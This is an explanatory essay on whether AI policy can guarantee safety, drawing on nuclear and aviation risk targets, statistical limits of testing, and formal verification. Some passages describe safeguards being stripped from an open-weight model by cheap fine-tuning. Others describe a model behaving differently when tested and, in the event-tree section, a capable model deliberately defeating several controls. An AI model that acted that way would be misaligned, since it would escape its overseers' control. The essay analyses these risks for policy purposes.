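# Can policy guarantee that transformative AI is safe, or only shape its pace and distribution?

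## The question and its terms

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, company policies and public institutions that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists proposals including temporary and permanent pauses on development, licences, safety practices inside companies, controls on the inputs to AI, and new international bodies. Some supporters of these proposals say their policy would keep people safe from catastrophe, while others say only that it would slow the technology down, or settle who gets it and who shares in the gains.

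The difference matters most when someone has to judge the result. Suppose one regulator promises that no unsafe AI system will come onto the market. Another promises that the most capable systems will be released a year later than the companies planned, and will go first to defenders, the hospitals, banks and power companies that need to fix their software before attackers get the same tools. Five years later, a parliamentary committee asks both regulators whether they kept their promises. The second can show the companies' old release plans, the actual release dates, and a record of who received access when. The first has no comparable evidence. She clearly failed if a disaster happened, but even if none did, she still has to persuade the committee that the systems she approved were safe and that the country was not just lucky.

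Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on effects, nobody can test whether a model meets it before those effects arrive. The comparison with the industrial revolution is common. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses it for work and productivity, but compares the irreversible harms to those of nuclear technology. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late 2026. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. It comes up constantly in policy, partly because regulators can count chips, unlike future effects.

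### AI in late 2026

The question has become pressing because frontier developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an internal estimate that in March 2026 the company's AI agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is sensitive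 to which models are counted, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software certified it a day later, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records. The models' judgement still lags behind their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

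### Three kinds of promise

An absolute guarantee is a promise that a stated harm will not happen under any circumstances. A probabilistic guarantee is a promise that the chance of the harm will stay within a stated limit. That limit usually applies to the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A risk ceiling is a legal cap on the hazard that a developer may create. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and an absolute guarantee amounts to a claim that it is zero. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade and 63% over a century, so a risk ceiling means little unless it specifies how long it must hold.

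A conditional guarantee holds if stated assumptions hold, for example about how people use a system or how productive safety research turns out to be. It turns into an absolute guarantee, at least in the listener's mind, as soon as the speaker leaves the assumptions out. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment that gives an idea of how much an assumption can carry. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked one of Meta's language models for help in acquiring live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. They then spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model answered. Training the original had cost Meta an estimated $5 million. This was an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware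 can run and alter it. "The model refuses such requests" was therefore true on condition that nobody retrained it, and Meta had no practical way to enforce the condition. (Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.)

In practice, these kinds of guarantee mix. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is conditional because it covers only that use and setting, and "safe enough" usually implies a probability without stating it.

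### What policy can act on, and how anyone could tell

A government can try to lower the risk that a given AI system poses, for instance by requiring tests before release. It can also try to change when the system arrives, or to influence distribution, which covers who gets access to AI, who gains from it and who bears its harms. Pacing usually means deliberately moving the date at which developers build AI above a given capability. Supporters of pacing generally hope that the extra time will also reduce the risk, but that depends on how people use the time, which a promise about the date does not guarantee.

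Each of these aims has its own standard of success, the observable result people use to judge whether the policy worked. The standard for safety is lopsided because one catastrophe refutes an absolute guarantee, while a year without one does very little to confirm it, and the same holds for a risk ceiling.

To see the size of the gap, suppose the law caps the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year. The parliamentary committee thinks it equally likely that the approved systems sit exactly at this ceiling or that their true risk is 1 in 100 a year. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 99.99% if the developers met the ceiling and 99% if they did not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, one quiet year should raise the committee's confidence in the developers from 50% to about 50.2%, and ten quiet years should raise it to about 52.5%. A catastrophe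 in the first year would cut it to about 1%. That would nearly refute the claim that the developers met the ceiling, but not quite, because a 1-in-10,000 event can happen to a developer who kept within the law. To rule out a risk above the ceiling with 95% confidence from quiet years alone, the committee would need about 30,000 of them.

Even this is generous to the regulator, because it assumes that AI systems stay the same from one year to the next. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain that they had to update an international safety report within the year because an annual edition could not keep pace. They cite a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could finish half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. A year without incidents from the earlier systems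 is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the later ones.

So a regulator who promises safety has to rely on evidence other than the absence of disaster, such as tests, audits and warning thresholds. Makrehchi proposes that governance as a whole remains workable if audits, incident reports and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) reliably reduce harm, and is failing if harm grows faster than oversight. That seems a sensible test for fraud or discrimination, where harms happen often enough to be counted. It helps much less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases from which to measure a decline.

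Thresholds are also hard to use as a standard of success, because a model may cross one while the risk it poses is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A regulator who judged success by low risk would have passed the same models that a regulator using the threshold might have found in breach.

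Outsiders cannot easily settle which of the two would have been right. In the companion assessment, METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly because full disclosure might show other companies how to go faster. The commercial motive is a reason for suspicion, but the second argument is not obviously wrong. If it is right, publishing the evidence for a safety claim can add to the risk, and someone with access will have to check the claim for everyone else.

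Promises about dates are easier to check, up to a point. A regulator who promises "no model above this capability before January 2029" can check that against a calendar. "A year later than otherwise" is harder to check, because nobody can observe when the model would otherwise have arrived, and company plans slip for reasons unrelated to policy. It also matters which date the regulator records. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A calendar of public releases would have omitted them while they were already being used to develop the next generation.

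A rule about models "above this capability" also requires some agreement on how to measure capability, and at the end of 2026 there isn't much. METR's own researchers find that capability is getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks than projections from METR's benchmark imply, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, a pacing rule tied to benchmark scores would take effect too early. But a rule tied to public models' scores could take effect too late, because the companies' internal models may be much more capable.

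Suppose the regulator solves all of this and delays a model by exactly one year. If the developer learns nothing about controlling the model during that year, while thieves learn how to steal it, the risk will have increased even though the regulator delivered the promised delay.

Promises about access can be checked in much the same way, against a register instead of a calendar. An official can confirm that every approved hospital received the system before its general release. But the register can be completely accurate while an unlisted person runs a copy, and copies are small. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, a leading open-weight model when they wrote, is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which they say would fit on most modern smartphones. The public can therefore verify that a promise about access was kept, but cannot tell from the register whether it is any safer.

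### The main positions

People who argue about AI policy in late 2026 hold roughly four views of what it can achieve, though some would accept more than one.

Some hold that developers must first show that their systems are safe. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wants a pause until alignment and security have improved greatly. Arbel and colleagues make a legal case for precaution and for oversight before release, because nobody can yet know the technology's costs or benefits with certainty.

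OpenAI's stated policy fits the view that people can reduce risk step by step. The company wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its successors, so that the public can debate which safeguards more powerful systems need while development continues.

On a third view, the most policy can do is provide more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this view. ETV Bharat reports that in September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, though he does not claim that policy can do nothing else. thezvi concludes more bluntly that people need more time, having seen no plan under which a superintelligence built in 2027 would be likely to turn out well. The 2027 date is a contested forecast, but it explains why people would fight over a single year. Eli Lifland of the AI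 Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic.

The last view is that regulation itself does harm. Among those with power over the outcome, President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia come closest to it. Both rejected Amodei's slowdown, though that does not mean they oppose every rule, and Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the general argument more fully. It recalls the early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor car. Legislators knew the danger of runaway horses and regulated cars as if they posed the same one. The rule held cars to walking pace, which removed most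 of their benefit, and it gave bystanders a false sense of security, because they had no need to learn how to behave around fast traffic.

This is a fair warning to anyone who promises safety from a technology that regulators do not yet understand. It has less force if society might not recover from the first serious accident, whereas motorists in the 1890s could learn from theirs. Arbel and colleagues also dispute the assumption that regulation reduces the benefits of AI. They argue that without guardrails, those benefits will either fail to appear or go to a select few, while everyone else bears the risk.

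## Numerical safety targets in nuclear power and aviation

Even after decades of learning how nuclear reactors and airliners fail, regulators promise only that the risk is very small, not zero, and they sometimes put a number on it. In the United States, the legal groundwork for this approach came partly from disputes over chemicals.

### What "safe" means in American law

Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. On that basis it cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four of the five justices in the majority held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA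 had to show a significant risk at the old limit before it could impose a lower one. (The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought that Congress had unlawfully left the agency to decide how much safety to require.)

Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples to explain what counts as a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol fumes killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well act. He left OSHA to judge the risks between these two, which differ by a factor of a million. He added that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could keep monitoring workers exposed below the limit to check its assumptions.

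The time period matters as much here as it did for the risk ceilings in the previous section. Industry witnesses testified that, even on the most cautious extrapolation, exposure at the old benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that rate would kill about 1 worker in 2,000, which is not far from the risk that Stevens thought might justify action.

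Congress had tried a zero-risk rule in 1958. The Delaney clause bars any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Representative James Delaney proposed it after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite, in food, as the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts. Scientists had told Congress that they could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so zero was a reasonable choice.

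The Delaney Clause, which banned food additives found to cause cancer, became harder to defend once scientists could estimate very small risks. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes under a matching clause for colour additives. Its reviewers put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for one dye and 1 in 9 million for the other. The D.C. Circuit held in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), "with some reluctance", that the law forbade both. The judges noted that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer who gave up a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one that caused no cancer but poisoned 1 user in 10 million.

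Pesticides raised the same problem on a larger scale. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to allow residues in processed food if the risk was negligible, but the Ninth Circuit refused to let it. According to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* (October 1996), the Delaney Clause kept apparently safer new pesticides off the market while older, worse ones stayed on it. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause that year and required "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. The FDA already used that test for additives in general, and Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) points out that nobody had ever taken it to mean zero risk.

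The clause still covers additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a food colouring, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, although the hormonal mechanism responsible does not occur in humans. The agency said in the same notice that the science did not support claims of a risk to people.

The Delaney clause has worked as an absolute guarantee, but of something narrower than its supporters wanted. Because officials control the list of approved additives, they can guarantee that nothing on it has a positive cancer test, but not that fewer people will get cancer. At times, keeping such additives off the list has made it harder to reduce cancer.

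### Reactors: a standard without a number, and numbers without legal force

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection" but does not define the term. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation in the mid-1970s. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that early regulators worked without probabilities. They postulated severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. They accepted some residual risk without calculating it because no method for doing so existed until 1975.

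Adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and the NRC can judge it case by case, according to principles from one of its commissioners, William Ostendorff, in an American Nuclear Society article. The NRC can weigh costs only when it asks for more safety than adequate protection requires. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that let it consider cost in setting that level, according to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

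The demand for numbers grew after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986, which an NRC policy paper sets out. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first objective allows a risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The second allows roughly 1 in 500,000.

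The NRC did not make these objectives a regulation, and its binding standard has no number, but the objectives shaped later regulations. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough", according to an NRC (1998) paper.

Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million a year at one plant, so engineers calculate it. The method is probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst starts with something that could begin an accident, lists the safeguards that should stop it, and draws a branch for the success or failure of each one. This diagram is an event tree. Multiplying the chances along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence. Here is a short example with illustrative numbers:

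| Step | Chance | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | Once in 20 years | 1 in 20 |
| The emergency diesel generators all fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run down and the core overheats | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |

A real assessment contains many such sequences, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of those that end with a damaged core. These probabilities come from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and from estimates of human error, which are much less certain. The first full study, which the NRC published in 1975, estimated the total probability of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Five years later, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melt. According to the NRC history, the committee doubted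 that anyone could demonstrate a much lower rate with confidence, because of sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melted core could lead to a large release of radioactivity.

The committee was right to worry about multiple failures. The multiplication in the table is valid only if the generators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the grid has already failed. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood both cuts the grid connection and disables the generators, leaving a 50% chance of restoring power in time. That sequence has a frequency of 1 in 2,000 per year, ten times the total in the table. Something close to this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the power lines, a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

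### Comparing the predictions with the record

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three severe core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about a third. The estimated rate for many individual plants is close to or below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate across all reactors were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 900.

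The physicist Suvrat Raju made a fuller version of this comparison in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) and concluded that the record rules out the industry's figures with high confidence. Defenders of the method reply that a worldwide count mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, which put it outside the scope of American risk assessments. Operators also changed their plants after each accident. The count is also open to dispute. If each melted reactor at Fukushima counts separately, the total is five, and the chance of five or more at a rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 5%. But counting them separately treats three results of one tsunami as independent events. Some critics also include partial meltdowns in early reactors, which raises the historical rate.

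Restricting the comparison to American plants avoids most of these objections but also discards most of the data. Those plants have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with the 1-in-10,000 goal but also with a rate almost ten times as high. The record is therefore evidence against the most optimistic claims for the world's reactors as they were built and run, but seventy years of nuclear power have not provided enough data to confirm the target.

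Risk assessment has been more useful for finding weak points than for estimating total risk. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and operator error when regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe. Four years later, a small leak and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a much smaller number. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this figure on the accident record, in which serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million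 per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the limit among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit for a "major" failure, one that noticeably increases the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, is about 1 in 100,000 flight hours. The category a manufacturer chooses therefore determines how often a failure is allowed to happen, and the wrong choice can be dangerous, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX.

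Boeing gave the MAX new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It measured the wing's angle to the airflow with a single sensor. Boeing's analysts assumed that if the software activated by mistake in normal flight, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. They therefore classed the failure as "major", which allowed the software to depend on one sensor. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

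In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews faced several alarms at once, and 346 people died in the two crashes. American investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement alone, without the alarms that a failed sensor would also trigger. The MAX had flown over a million hours by the second crash, so its crash rate was on the order of a thousand times the target rate for a catastrophic failure.

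Boeing's certified figure held only under an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested realistically. That assumption, rather than the arithmetic, was the problem. The regulator could also be slow to act on its own estimates. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the ban lasted 20 months.

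### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Neither Boeing nor the FAA could have run the software long enough to measure a failure rate this low.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* trials without a failure. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The parliamentary committee's 30,000 quiet years in the previous section came from the same formula.

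To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel reduces this to about 340 years. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. It also usually leads to a repair, which changes the system, so the tester has to start again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered whether extrapolation could replace the long test, since programs tend to fail less often as programmers remove bugs. They concluded that it could not, because the last few bugs appear so rarely that collecting enough data on them takes about as long as the original test.

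Their other argument concerns redundancy. Hardware engineers can combine three computers that each fail once in 1,000 hours, and if the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one program share the same bugs, so they fail together. Separate teams can write separate versions, but in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Showing by testing that two versions fail independently requires measuring how often they fail together, which again requires the impossible test.

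Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software, but they left open whether a program could be that reliable. Engineers can still argue that it is from the simplicity of its design, mathematical proof or experience with similar programs, though their confidence then rests almost entirely on that reasoning rather than on tests. Aviation regulators in effect accept this limit. They require a more demanding development process for programs whose failure would be worse, and do not ask for a software failure rate. So even in aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure covers the hardware but not the software, which is the part of an airliner that most resembles AI.

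The formula also applies to a language model. If a developer tries 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one, the developer can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 3 in 10,000 such requests. If the public then sends a million of them, the test result is consistent with up to 300 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble real use, and that assumption fails if users are more inventive than the testers or if the model behaves differently when tested.

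### How far the analogy extends to frontier AI

Numerical targets were workable for reactors and airliners because engineers knew most of the ways these machines could fail, the designs stayed much the same for decades, operators kept long records, and a regulator could shut down a reactor or ground an airliner. Frontier AI partly meets each of these conditions.

Some of its failure modes are well understood, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, or thieves who copy its parameters. An analyst could draw an event tree for the theft and estimate most of the branches from experience with other computer systems. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that is more capable than the people testing it. Designs are far less stable. An airline may fly one type of aircraft for thirty years, whereas a frontier developer replaces its best model within months, and the evidence of speed-up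 at Anthropic suggests that the interval will not get longer. (The MAX was itself a small change to a design from the 1960s, so stability is no guarantee either.)

There are a great many records of ordinary AI use, including ordinary failures, but none of an AI catastrophe and few public ones of unreleased models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a government could order it to, but no one can recall an open-weight model. American developers also have no equivalent of a reactor licence that an agency could suspend.

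Supporters of the analogy can point out that nuclear regulators did not start with these advantages. They licensed reactors for two decades before anyone could calculate the risk, and the first estimates were crude. When the NRC's advisory committee asked for numerical goals in 1979, it admitted that decisions would often have to rest on engineering judgement, and wanted the numbers as yardsticks for it. On this view, AI regulators should publish rough estimates now and correct them as evidence comes in. Making the estimates would at least show which safeguards matter most, as the 1975 study did for reactors.

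The best reply is that a model, unlike a pump, may work against its safeguards. An event tree multiplies the safeguards' chances of failure on the assumption that they fail independently. But whatever lets a model defeat one safeguard will probably help it defeat the next, so the chances can no longer be multiplied this way. The flood at Fukushima happened to disable several safeguards at once, and a capable model might do the same on purpose in any situation where its goals conflict with the controls. The nearest nuclear equivalent is sabotage, which the advisory committee gave as one of its reasons for doubting very low risk estimates.

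This reply seems right about models that might resist control, but too sweeping about everything else. Theft, misuse by outsiders and malfunction all follow sequences that analysts can study, and a rough number is better than none for those. The nuclear committee's response to its own doubts also looks worth copying. It asked for a separate limit on what escapes if the core melts, instead of relying on a very low chance of meltdown.

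If AI regulators did want a numerical target, the nuclear one would be hard to meet. When a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly probability that it happens. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure in the parliamentary example, would therefore let everyone on Earth face 200 times the risk that the NRC's goal allows for a person living next to a reactor.

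## Proposals to prove AI systems safe mathematically

A test shows that a program worked on the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. *seL4* gives the example of a few lines of code that divide the smaller of two numbers by the larger. A tester who tries 4 and 2, and then 8 and 16, has run every line without seeing a fault. The code still crashes on −1 and 0, because it divides by zero. Anyone who tries to prove that it never crashes will find the bug, because the proof will fail on that case.

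Proving facts about programs in this way, usually with software that checks each step, is called formal verification. Some researchers want to extend it to advanced AI. If it worked, a regulator would not have to infer a tiny failure rate from a test too long to run, which was the problem with aircraft software. No other proposal would offer as strong a guarantee, though this one would still be conditional.

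### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard form of the idea. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn of catastrophe. The paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that experiments alone cannot show this.

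The proposed scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines in the same mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification, assuming the world model is right. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof that the system never breaks the specification. If that is too hard, it can produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

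Each part can be weak or strong. A world model might be a neural network that nobody understands, or a set of equations that experts have checked line by line. A specification might cover one narrow property or, at the unreachable top of the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues, everything people want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues do not count ordinary testing as verification, however thorough it is.

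If a verifier checks every output before it takes effect, nobody needs to know how the AI produced it.

### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already claimed more boldly in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would check the proof and would not run code without one. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and one widely used checker takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the legal rules to drug approval, where a company must satisfy the FDA before it sells a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the requirements.

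They also expect that the final deployed systems will mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite these as code.

Their argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms permits can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. So if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it.

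The logic is sound for a fully described finite machine, but it supports less than Tegmark and Omohundro want it to. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. The absence of a known proof therefore does not show that a flaw exists, let alone that an attacker could find it. The theorem also applies only to the description of the machine, and an attacker may exploit a difference between that description and the real machine. The claim that only proof can make AI controllable is close to true by definition if "controllable" means "guaranteed by proof". If it means "safe enough in practice", Tegmark and Omohundro have shown that proof would be very valuable, but not that nothing else could work.

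### A worked example: an insulin pump

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump for someone with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and proposes a dose. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, so a small program between the AI and the pump can reduce any dose.

The specification is that blood glucose, *G*, never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50, that nothing else lowers it, and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 15. It also assumes that the program knows *I*, the number of units that the pump has delivered but that have not yet acted. The program allows a dose *d* only if

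(sensor reading − 15) − 50 × (*I* + *d*) ≥ 70.

The proof that this works uses the quantity *M* = *G* − 50*I*, the glucose level that would remain if all the pending insulin acted at full strength. The proof requires *M* to be at least 70 when the pump is switched on.

- When an amount *x* of the pending insulin acts, *G* falls by at most 50*x*, while 50*I* falls by exactly 50*x*. So *M* does not fall.
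- When the patient eats, *G* rises, and so does *M*.
- When the pump delivers a dose, *M* falls by 50*d*. But the true glucose level is at least the reading minus 15, so the program's rule keeps *M* at 70 or more.

*M* therefore never falls below 70. Since *I* cannot be negative, *G* is never less than *M*, so the patient's glucose never falls below 70 either.

If the sensor reads 180 with one unit pending, the largest dose the program allows is 0.9 units. If the AI asks for two, the pump delivers 0.9. The proof does not mention the AI, so it holds even if the AI is faulty or malicious. It does depend on every assumption in the world model:

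| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Only insulin lowers glucose | The patient goes for a run |
| One unit lowers glucose by at most 50 | The patient becomes more sensitive to insulin |
| The sensor is within 15 of the truth | A drug interferes with the sensor and makes it read high |
| The program knows how much insulin is pending | The patient also injects some by hand |
| The pump delivers the dose it receives | A valve sticks open |

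A pump that never delivered any insulin would also satisfy the specification, and the patient would die. The designers could add an upper limit on glucose, but then they would have to prove that the program allows enough insulin after a large meal. That would be hard because of the same cautious dose limits that simplified the first proof. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by only 20, the 1.9 units that the program permits in total would bring it from 180 down to 142, and a bigger rise would take hours to correct.

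Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the guarantee holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The pump takes about 105,000 steps a year. Over a year, this lower bound is 90% if *ε* is 1 in a million, but 35% if *ε* is 1 in 100,000. The patient's real chances are better, because most modelling errors do no harm, but the proof does not show how much better. Somebody also has to estimate *ε* from data, and that estimate is subject to the same statistical limits as testing.

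The same paper therefore recommends monitoring the world model while the system runs and switching to a backup if the model looks wrong. For the pump, the backup might stop the insulin and sound an alarm, which is reasonable for an hour but dangerous if it lasts a day.

### What a proof cost before AI: seL4

seL4 is the standard benchmark for how much work a large proof takes. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the computer. Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, proved in 2009 that its code always does what its specification describes.

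The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof covered about 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. It took about 20 person-years, of which around nine went into general tools and methods and eleven into seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, puts the total, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years.

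In the last stage of the proof alone, the team uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing and other checks had found only 16. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. To make verification easier, the team had also accepted limits that few commercial software developers would, such as proving the kernel only for a single processor and mostly blocking interruptions while it ran.

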